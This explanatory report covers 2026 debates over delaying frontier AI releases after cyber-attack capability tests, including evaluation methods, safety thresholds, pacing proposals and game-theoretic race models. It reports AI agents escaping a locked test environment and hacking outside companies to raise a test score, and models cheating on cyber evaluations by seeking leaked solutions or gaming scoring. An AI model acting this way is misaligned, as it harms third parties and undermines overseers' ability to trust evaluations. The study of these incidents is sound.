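# Slowing the release of frontier AI models after cyber-attack capability tests: competition, public pressure and the record of restraint

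## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

In 2026 the leading AI developers trained models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Companies, their employees, governments and the public have since argued over whether to withhold such models, and for how long.

In outline, a company must decide whether to delay releasing a fully or nearly trained model that tests show can attack well-defended systems. The model's protections against misuse are incomplete or may not be good enough. Waiting would give engineers time to strengthen them and give the maintainers of other software time to repair it. But rivals are close behind or slightly ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic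 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that waits that long may lose its lead, and the public may get an equally capable model anyway from a less careful developer.

On 7 August, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in a forthcoming model called Astra. Twenty-seven days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra, to businesses first, and described it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

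### Flaws, exploits and tests

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its hacking ability is a by-product of more general skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company announced in April, to general strength in coding and reasoning, the same abilities customers pay for.

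Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider in. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to those who maintain the software, so no fix exists yet. An *exploit* is code or a method that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for tight security that runs firewalls, among other things. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash an OpenBSD machine remotely by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw, and it stopped being a zero-day. A machine whose owner has not installed the fix is still open to the attack, which is one reason a few weeks can matter.

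An attacker who found that flaw first would have done much the same work up to the last step. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and the surest proof that it is serious is a working exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calls such abilities "dual use".

Because of this overlap, *safeguards* strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes block legitimate security work. Safeguards are measures against misuse or unauthorized action: refusals that developers train into the model, misuse classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests), monitoring, and limits on access. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

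A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, run by the developer or an outside body before or after release. The hardest success reported in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was the full takeover of a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for triggering alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed. The institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to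 clear all cyberattack* puts both models well above that trend.

Somebody then has to turn a score into a decision. Developers write their rules for this in a *safety framework*, a published document on which capabilities require which safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in such a framework that triggers added safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach Critical for cyber-attack in either of two ways:

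- it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human intervention;
- it can devise new strategies of attack against well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, which it did on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

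### Four acts that news reports confuse

A company that announces restraint may be doing any of four things, and they protect against different dangers.

*Restricted access* means giving a model only to chosen users, such as organisations that defend software and networks. Its opposite, *general release*, makes a model available to any paying customer or to the public. Anthropic chose restricted access for Mythos Preview in April. A company can also restrict part of a model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

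A *release delay* holds a trained model back from general release for a time. Its developer can still use the model inside the company and train the next one. What happened to GPT-6 Astra in late summer was partly a delay of this kind, and it ended quickly. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, Horne (2026) expected the model to reach paying ChatGPT users within a week of 3 September.

A *training pause* stops or postpones the training of a model, whether or not any release date moves. OpenAI paused training after an accident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, a two-week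 stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

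*Pacing* means deliberately limiting the rate of capability progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower improvement in model capabilities and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One way to pace development is to require a waiting period between training a stronger model and using it to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

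Reporters often mix these up. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote that Amodei had asked companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools, which would be a release delay, but he had asked them to slow the improvement of those tools. The summary line above Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, says Astra was "paused" a month before its launch, but OpenAI had announced a halt only to activities that fell short of its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* mentions a slowed release, paused internal work and slower development without clearly distinguishing them. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI did some of each within a few weeks and put the word "pacing" at the top of its own account of a training pause.

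A release delay keeps a model away from malicious outsiders but does nothing about a model that attacks from inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. A training pause can address this second danger if engineers use the time to secure the training environment.

The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours an early pause. With other research continuing, the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research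 by a median of about two weeks, assuming Anthropic keeps it up throughout the coming acceleration. The model's uncertainty is very wide. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was measuring the effect on a company's place in a race, so his judgement is compatible with Lifland's estimate of when the danger arrives.

### Who takes part

Developers make most of the decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the delays of 2026, and their main American rivals are Google, Meta and xAI. The developers' employees have become a separate party to the dispute. In July more than a thousand of them, from several competing companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expected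 opponents to ignore this.

Outside evaluators supply much of the evidence that does not come from developers. Some, such as the AI Security Institute, work for governments, while others, such as METR, are independent. Amodei wants every frontier company to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

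The US government has become involved in stages, so far mostly through voluntary arrangements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order on 2 June led to a scheme under which companies may submit models up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but kept the text private. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only the companies they briefed know what is in it. In September, six companies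 signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The public has the least direct influence over any of this, though it depends on the banks, hospitals and power grids that run on the software in question. Pressure for a slowdown used to come mainly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. By late July, when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it was also coming from chief scientists.

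Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot recall the model or control its use, so it can no longer restrict access or add safeguards. Chinese open-weight models in particular are closing the gap with the American frontier, and American companies and officials cite them as a reason not to slow down alone. In July a group of makers and users of open models published a letter defending openness, which Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's reply focused on misuse for cyber and biological attacks and on authoritarian governments, and the company insisted that it had never sought a ban on open weights.

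### Main events, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders.
- **May:** Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government testing before release.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs the order for a voluntary review framework.
- **4 June:** Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first frontier developer to do so, by Axios' account.
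- **June:** Anthropic releases a safer version of Mythos.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs.
- **28 July:** employees of the frontier companies publish their statement on pacing.
- **4 August:** the White House briefs companies on its framework.
- **7 August:** OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.
- **18 August:** OpenAI reports its two-week training pause.
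- **28 August:** OpenAI restarts its large training run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** the phased release of Astra begins.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes a three-step plan for pacing.
- **29 September:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its cyber capabilities for security professionals.
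- **30 November:** Amodei proposes legislation and discloses Anthropic's pretraining delay.
- **1 December:** Lifland replies that these steps fall short and argues for a pause as soon as possible.

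## How cyber-attack tests are run and how a result becomes a warning

Evaluators measure cyber-offence capability with four main types of test, which range from small puzzles to attacks on whole simulated networks. In each type, the evaluator typically puts the model in an isolated computer system with ordinary security tools, gives it a goal and a budget, and lets it work without human help. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Developers normally switch their safeguards off for these tests to find out what the model can do before they decide how to restrain it.

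### Contest puzzles

The simplest tests come from human hacking contests. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the evaluator hides a string of characters in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it returns the string. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four difficulty levels, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

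A puzzle tests one skill by itself. The model knows that there is something to find, nobody defends the system, and a clumsy attempt carries no penalty. Solutions to some contest puzzles are also public. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a model can pass because it saw the solutions in training.

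*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI calculates its doubling time from these puzzles. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period. In November 2025 the curve showed this length doubling every eight months, which implies less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth a year.

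Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then reached the limit of what the puzzles can measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI cannot tell how long a task must be before either model becomes unreliable. AISI also does not know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

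The February estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. The speed is therefore fairly well established, though only for puzzles.

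### Exploits for known flaws

A more demanding test starts from a real flaw that the maintainers have already fixed. ExploitBench, which Anthropic and OpenAI use, contains 41 such flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the faulty version, a description of the flaw and the fix, and must write a working exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 marks per flaw for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

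Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on this test and Mythos Preview 69%. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the strongest model that Anthropic offered to everyone, scored 40%. Opus 4.8 was much further behind on a test that Anthropic built with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In that test, the model gets 50 groups of crashes in an outdated Firefox and must turn one into an exploit that can read and copy a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

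Tests of this type don't require the model to find the flaw. They also use incomplete targets. The Firefox test, for example, runs the browser's code engine without the sandbox that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. A high score still means more risk for people who install updates late, because their software still has known flaws.

### The search for unknown flaws

Here the evaluator gives the model up-to-date software and no hint about where to look. Anthropic's version uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects and grades the model on how much control it gains over the program. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80% of cases but took full control in only 13 cases, one more than Mythos Preview. Crashing software is evidently much easier for these models than taking control of it, and a reported count of "vulnerabilities found" can include both without distinguishing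 them.

The security company Irregular, which tests models for several developers, goes further with a suite called FrontierCyber. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's successes included taking control of a widely used database server and finding a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app alter text messages it had permission only to read.

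Memorised answers are less of a worry in tests that use new flaws, because those flaws have no published solutions. But these tests still have no defenders watching, and finding a way into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that the model has to cross step by step. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview took it over in three of ten attempts in April. The network has about 20 machines, and the model starts with a foothold inside, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, cost roughly $85.

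Counting only full takeovers misses partial progress. In the AI Security Institute's (AISI) April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI notes that both improvements came without a new model release, so a test of an early version can be out of date by the time the public reads it. GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

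Later Anthropic models have matched or slightly exceeded that level. Mythos 5 took over the network in six of ten attempts but failed at Cooling Tower. The blogger onyxdigital reports in *It was in the system card* that Claude Opus 5, released in July, took over the network in eight of ten. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributed any cyber skill to general improvement.

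AISI has added a range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. These partly make up for the lack of live defenders. According to AISI's statement in Anthropic's system card, no model had completed the range by June, though the best attempts reached step 21 of the 23 needed for a full takeover. AISI concluded only that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is already inside.

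The ranges may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because the attacker could use a larger computing budget than the evaluator. AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

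### Where High ends and Critical begins

To reach a decision, a developer has to compare the test scores with the wording of a threshold. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was at this level.

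A model meets the stricter Critical threshold if it can either exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The two definitions differ largely in degree. "Reasonably hardened" in one becomes "hardened" in the other, and useful flaws become flaws of every severity. Neither contains a number, so it is unclear how many systems count as "many". The Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement among developers even on what best practice in security is, so two careful experts could disagree about the same results. It advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together rather than rely on any single test, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

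Other companies use different thresholds. Anthropic has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs human input for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive methods and shows "adaptive persistence", which presumably means keeping its hold on a network as circumstances change. A test range without live defenders could hardly show this, so a model might have the Tier 2 ability for some time before an ordinary range test revealed it. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still added safeguards against cyber misuse to the public version because the scores were so high.

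### The warning of 7 August

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, drawing on a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. Although it was still measuring the model, it tightened security at once.

This is a precautionary rule. The developer acts as if a model has crossed the threshold until tests show that it has not, whereas under an ordinary rule the developer treats the model as safe until tests show that it has crossed. A developer that follows the precautionary rule accepts more *false alarms*, which restrict models that lack the dangerous capability, in order to have fewer *misses*, which leave dangerous models without the protection they need.

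Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. If the precautions work, acting early is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability exceeds 5%. Nobody knows the real ratio for a model like Astra. Still, a company can lift a restriction the next week but cannot undo a successful attack on a power grid, which is a reason to act at a fairly low probability.

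A developer can rule out a capability only with a test hard enough for the model to fail. Once models pass nearly every test, developers can't rule out the capability in any new model, whatever its real ability. Under the rule, every release would then come with a warning, and people would stop listening. Harder tests are the obvious remedy, and OpenAI needed some within weeks.

### The evidence behind the finding of 1 September

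Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) casts doubt on this score because the flaws in the test are old enough that the training data may have included descriptions of them, and perhaps of ways to exploit them. This problem is known as *contamination*. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to get in, which earned full marks. An attacker would also count this as a success, but it demonstrates recall more than the skill the test was built to measure.

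OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to the blog noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's fall from 100% to 39% may reflect a difference in scoring as well as contamination. ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of full success. The comparison between the two models is safer, and Astra scored more than three times as high. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which memorisation would not explain. OpenAI is reporting both to the maintainers.

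| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known V8 flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newer set (20 V8 flaws, June–August 2026) | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (869 known flaws, no marks for partial progress) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets, nearly all with unknown flaws) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (226 challenges on real products) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
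| CyScenarioBench (long attacks in several stages, average success) | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks (average success) | 51% | 52% |

Automated scores could not show whether Astra met the first Critical condition, which concerns what a model can do against real, hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because in most AI-assisted security research, a person chooses where the model looks and redirects it when it reaches a dead end.

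After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, including an escape from the sandbox. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has not named either product because some machines may still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot check how well protected the targets were.

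Irregular's results are less consistent with the label. Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven challenges in the top class, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The test configuration for one successful browser attack had the sandbox switched off. However, OpenAI reports two successful attacks on targets it calls hardened.

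The two accounts need not contradict each other. OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work together for many hours with web access, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". There is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. The evidence that it can do so in "many" hardened critical systems is much weaker, since OpenAI describes only a browser and an operating system in its expert-led tests. There is even less evidence for the second condition, a new attack strategy from start to finish. CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing this, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of its ten scenarios.

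On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. Its summary of the finding follows the wording of the first condition. The shift from "cannot rule out" to "meets" was a judgement on the combined evidence, since no single score determines whether a model meets the threshold. The shift had less practical effect because OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's protections since the warning. Someone who thinks the Critical label was premature could still accept that treating Astra as Critical was prudent.

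### Whether the tests overstate the danger

Many of the tests are saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to tell them apart. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High capability for this reason, and Anthropic no longer runs Cybench, once a standard collection of contest puzzles. Sceptics are right that a perfect score on a saturated test proves little. But saturation mostly hides differences between models, which probably helped the sceptics in the spring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the claim that Mythos Preview was overhyped and found two sources of confusion. Some people had judged an earlier version of the model, and others had compared it with GPT-5.5 on tests where both had nearly perfect scores. Mythos Preview has a large lead in writing exploits on newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

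Models can also inflate their scores more directly, by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut in its cyber tests, such as searching the internet for the solution. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has found leaked solutions and attempts to game the scoring in its own tests. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes it has caught every successful cheat. Scores from evaluators who do not read transcripts deserve less trust.

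The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Critical is a level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI wrote the definition, built several of the tests, adjusted the scoring of others and announced the result. This could bias the result in either direction, because a company may want to advertise how powerful its product is, but may also want to stay below a threshold that brings delay and expense.

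Outside testing can produce results that are hard to dismiss as advertising. Irregular confirmed that Astra was a large step up from its predecessor, but also reported the Elite challenges it did not solve and its failure against fully hardened targets. OpenAI repeated both limitations in its system card. Anthropic published AISI's finding that Mythos 5 did no better than Mythos Preview on the main range and slightly worse on average on Doing Life. Before a release, however, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them see. They also measure capability and do not decide whether it amounts to Critical.

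The claim that smaller or older models find the same flaws is partly true. On CyberGym, a test in which the model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored only slightly higher, at 83.8%. The crashes used in the Firefox test were found by Opus 4.6, which is older than any of the models compared there. Opus 4.8 could seldom turn those crashes into exploits, and Mythos 5 did so ten times as often. Cheaper models could therefore produce a flood of bug reports nearly as well as the newest ones, but the newest were well ahead at producing working attacks.

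But that lead does not last long. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzles at less than half the cost per task. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, also trailed the leading American models when AISI and CAISI tested it together. These results can't be used to predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, because AISI does not assume that the gap will hold after a jump of that size.

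## Why competition makes it costly to wait alone

A developer that gets a test result like the one behind OpenAI's warning of 7 August has to estimate the danger and guess what its rivals will do while it waits. In July, Axios called the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Whether it is one depends on what each company gains or loses from each combination of choices.

### A model with two developers

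The following model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Two developers each have a new model whose safeguards are not ready. Each must release now or delay, without knowing what the other will do. A developer that releases alone gains *g*, mostly in customers. One that delays while its rival releases loses *l*. Every under-protected release also costs each developer *h*, whichever of them made it, because a serious attack would bring distrust and strict rules on the whole industry. A developer's payoff is then:

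- 0 if both delay;
- *g* − *h* if it alone releases;
- −*l* − *h* if only its rival releases;
- −2*h* if both release.

If the rival delays, a developer does better by releasing when *g* − *h* > 0, which means *h* < *g*. If the rival releases, the developer does better by releasing too when −2*h* > −*l* − *h*, which means *h* < *l*.

When *h* is below both *g* and *l*, each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does. Both release and both end up with −2*h*, although they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *h* lies between a smaller *g* and a larger *l*, each developer prefers to delay if the other delays and to release if the other releases. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, since each side will hold back if it is sure that the other will. When *h* is above both, each delays in any event. (If *l* were the smaller number and *h* lay between the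 two, each would want to release only if the other did not.)

With *g* = 3 and *l* = 4, three values of *h* give all three cases:

| Payoff to a developer | *h* = 2 | *h* = 3.5 | *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It alone releases | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only its rival releases | −6 | −7.5 | −9 |
| Both release | −4 | −7 | −10 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Delay is always best |

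In the middle column, a developer's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to delay. If it thinks the rival will delay with probability *p*, it does better by delaying when *p* exceeds (*l* − *h*)/(*l* − *g*), which is 50% here. That threshold would be 80% at *h* = 3.2 and 20% at *h* = 3.8. A small change in the expected harm can therefore make cooperation much easier or much harder.

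There is a little evidence about which game the real companies are playing. In January an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). That fits the assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that was sure of its rival's restraint would go ahead. Amodei said he would prefer such a pause, which fits either game, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both were speaking publicly in Davos about pausing in general, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with a finished model.

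A developer suffers the harm from a rival's release whatever it does itself, so only the harm that its own release adds affects its choice. The second release of a similar capability may add little, since attackers already have the first. Suppose the first release does 5 units of harm to each developer and the second only 1 more. Each would then delay if the other delayed, but once one had released, the other would follow. Even a very dangerous capability can therefore produce an assurance game, and a company can honestly believe both that a model is dangerous and that withholding it alone would achieve little.

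### What raises the harm a developer expects

The *h* in the model includes only the harm the developer suffers, and most of the damage from a cyber-attack falls on other people. If an attack did 50 units of damage, a developer that bore a tenth of it would have an *h* of 5 and would wait, while one that bore a twenty-fifth would have an *h* of 2 and would release.

Liability, reputation and regulation all increase the developer's share of the losses when its product fails. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they too profit from being early to market. Their most plausible answer is that these three forces already make drug companies pay for failures. They expected the same forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, regulators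 have trouble measuring its safety, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to guard more carefully against a disaster ten times larger than one that would already bankrupt it.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, though not over cyber-attacks, according to R&D World (2026). The suit alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks to minors, and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation, but does not think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Regulation can also affect the other side of the comparison, since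 a fine for releasing a model without adequate safeguards reduces *g*.

### Cooperation over repeated releases

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, define responsible development to include being willing to delay a release until the developer has established that the system is safe. They treat it as a *collective action problem*, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs above: a better outcome when both delay, a smaller loss for a company that delays alone, a smaller gain for one that releases alone, and a worse outcome when both release. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to *p* in the assurance game.

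Askell and colleagues argue that trust and incentives reinforce each other. A company that sees better reasons for its rival to cooperate will trust it more, and so becomes more likely to cooperate itself. Distrust spreads in the same way. They add that close competition makes the problem worse, because a company gains more by not cooperating when its rivals are just behind.

Restraint is easier to sustain when developers face the release decision again with every new model, because a company that stops delaying can expect its rivals to retaliate. In the left-hand column of the table, a developer that releases alone makes a one-time gain of 1. If its rival then stops delaying for good, the developer gets −4 instead of 0 in every later round. Restraint is worth keeping up as long as the developer gives the next round at least 20% of the weight of the present one, which is a low threshold.

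The condition could still fail if a developer can't see whether its rival is holding back, or doesn't expect to face similar decisions later. If a company thinks the next model could speed up its own research so much that nobody would catch up, it may treat the decision whether to hold back as the last one that matters. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

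### Small leads and knowledge of rivals

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, teams can give up safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If it fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

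Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster in the model. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. In the last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1. A leader can therefore take full precautions if it knows it is far ahead, but has to cut them to stay in front if it knows its lead is small.

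Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%, and having five teams instead of two raises all three to between 60% and 67%. The information result can reverse when enmity and μ are both low, so that teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) largely reversed this finding in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by changing one assumption. In the older model, the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck, so a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. When capabilities are public, rivals that turn out to be far apart then compete less, while rivals that turn out to be close cut corners. The first effect is stronger unless even a small lead nearly guarantees a win. They expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology iterates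 on an existing one. Successive frontier models arguably fit that description, so the older, more pessimistic result may apply to them.

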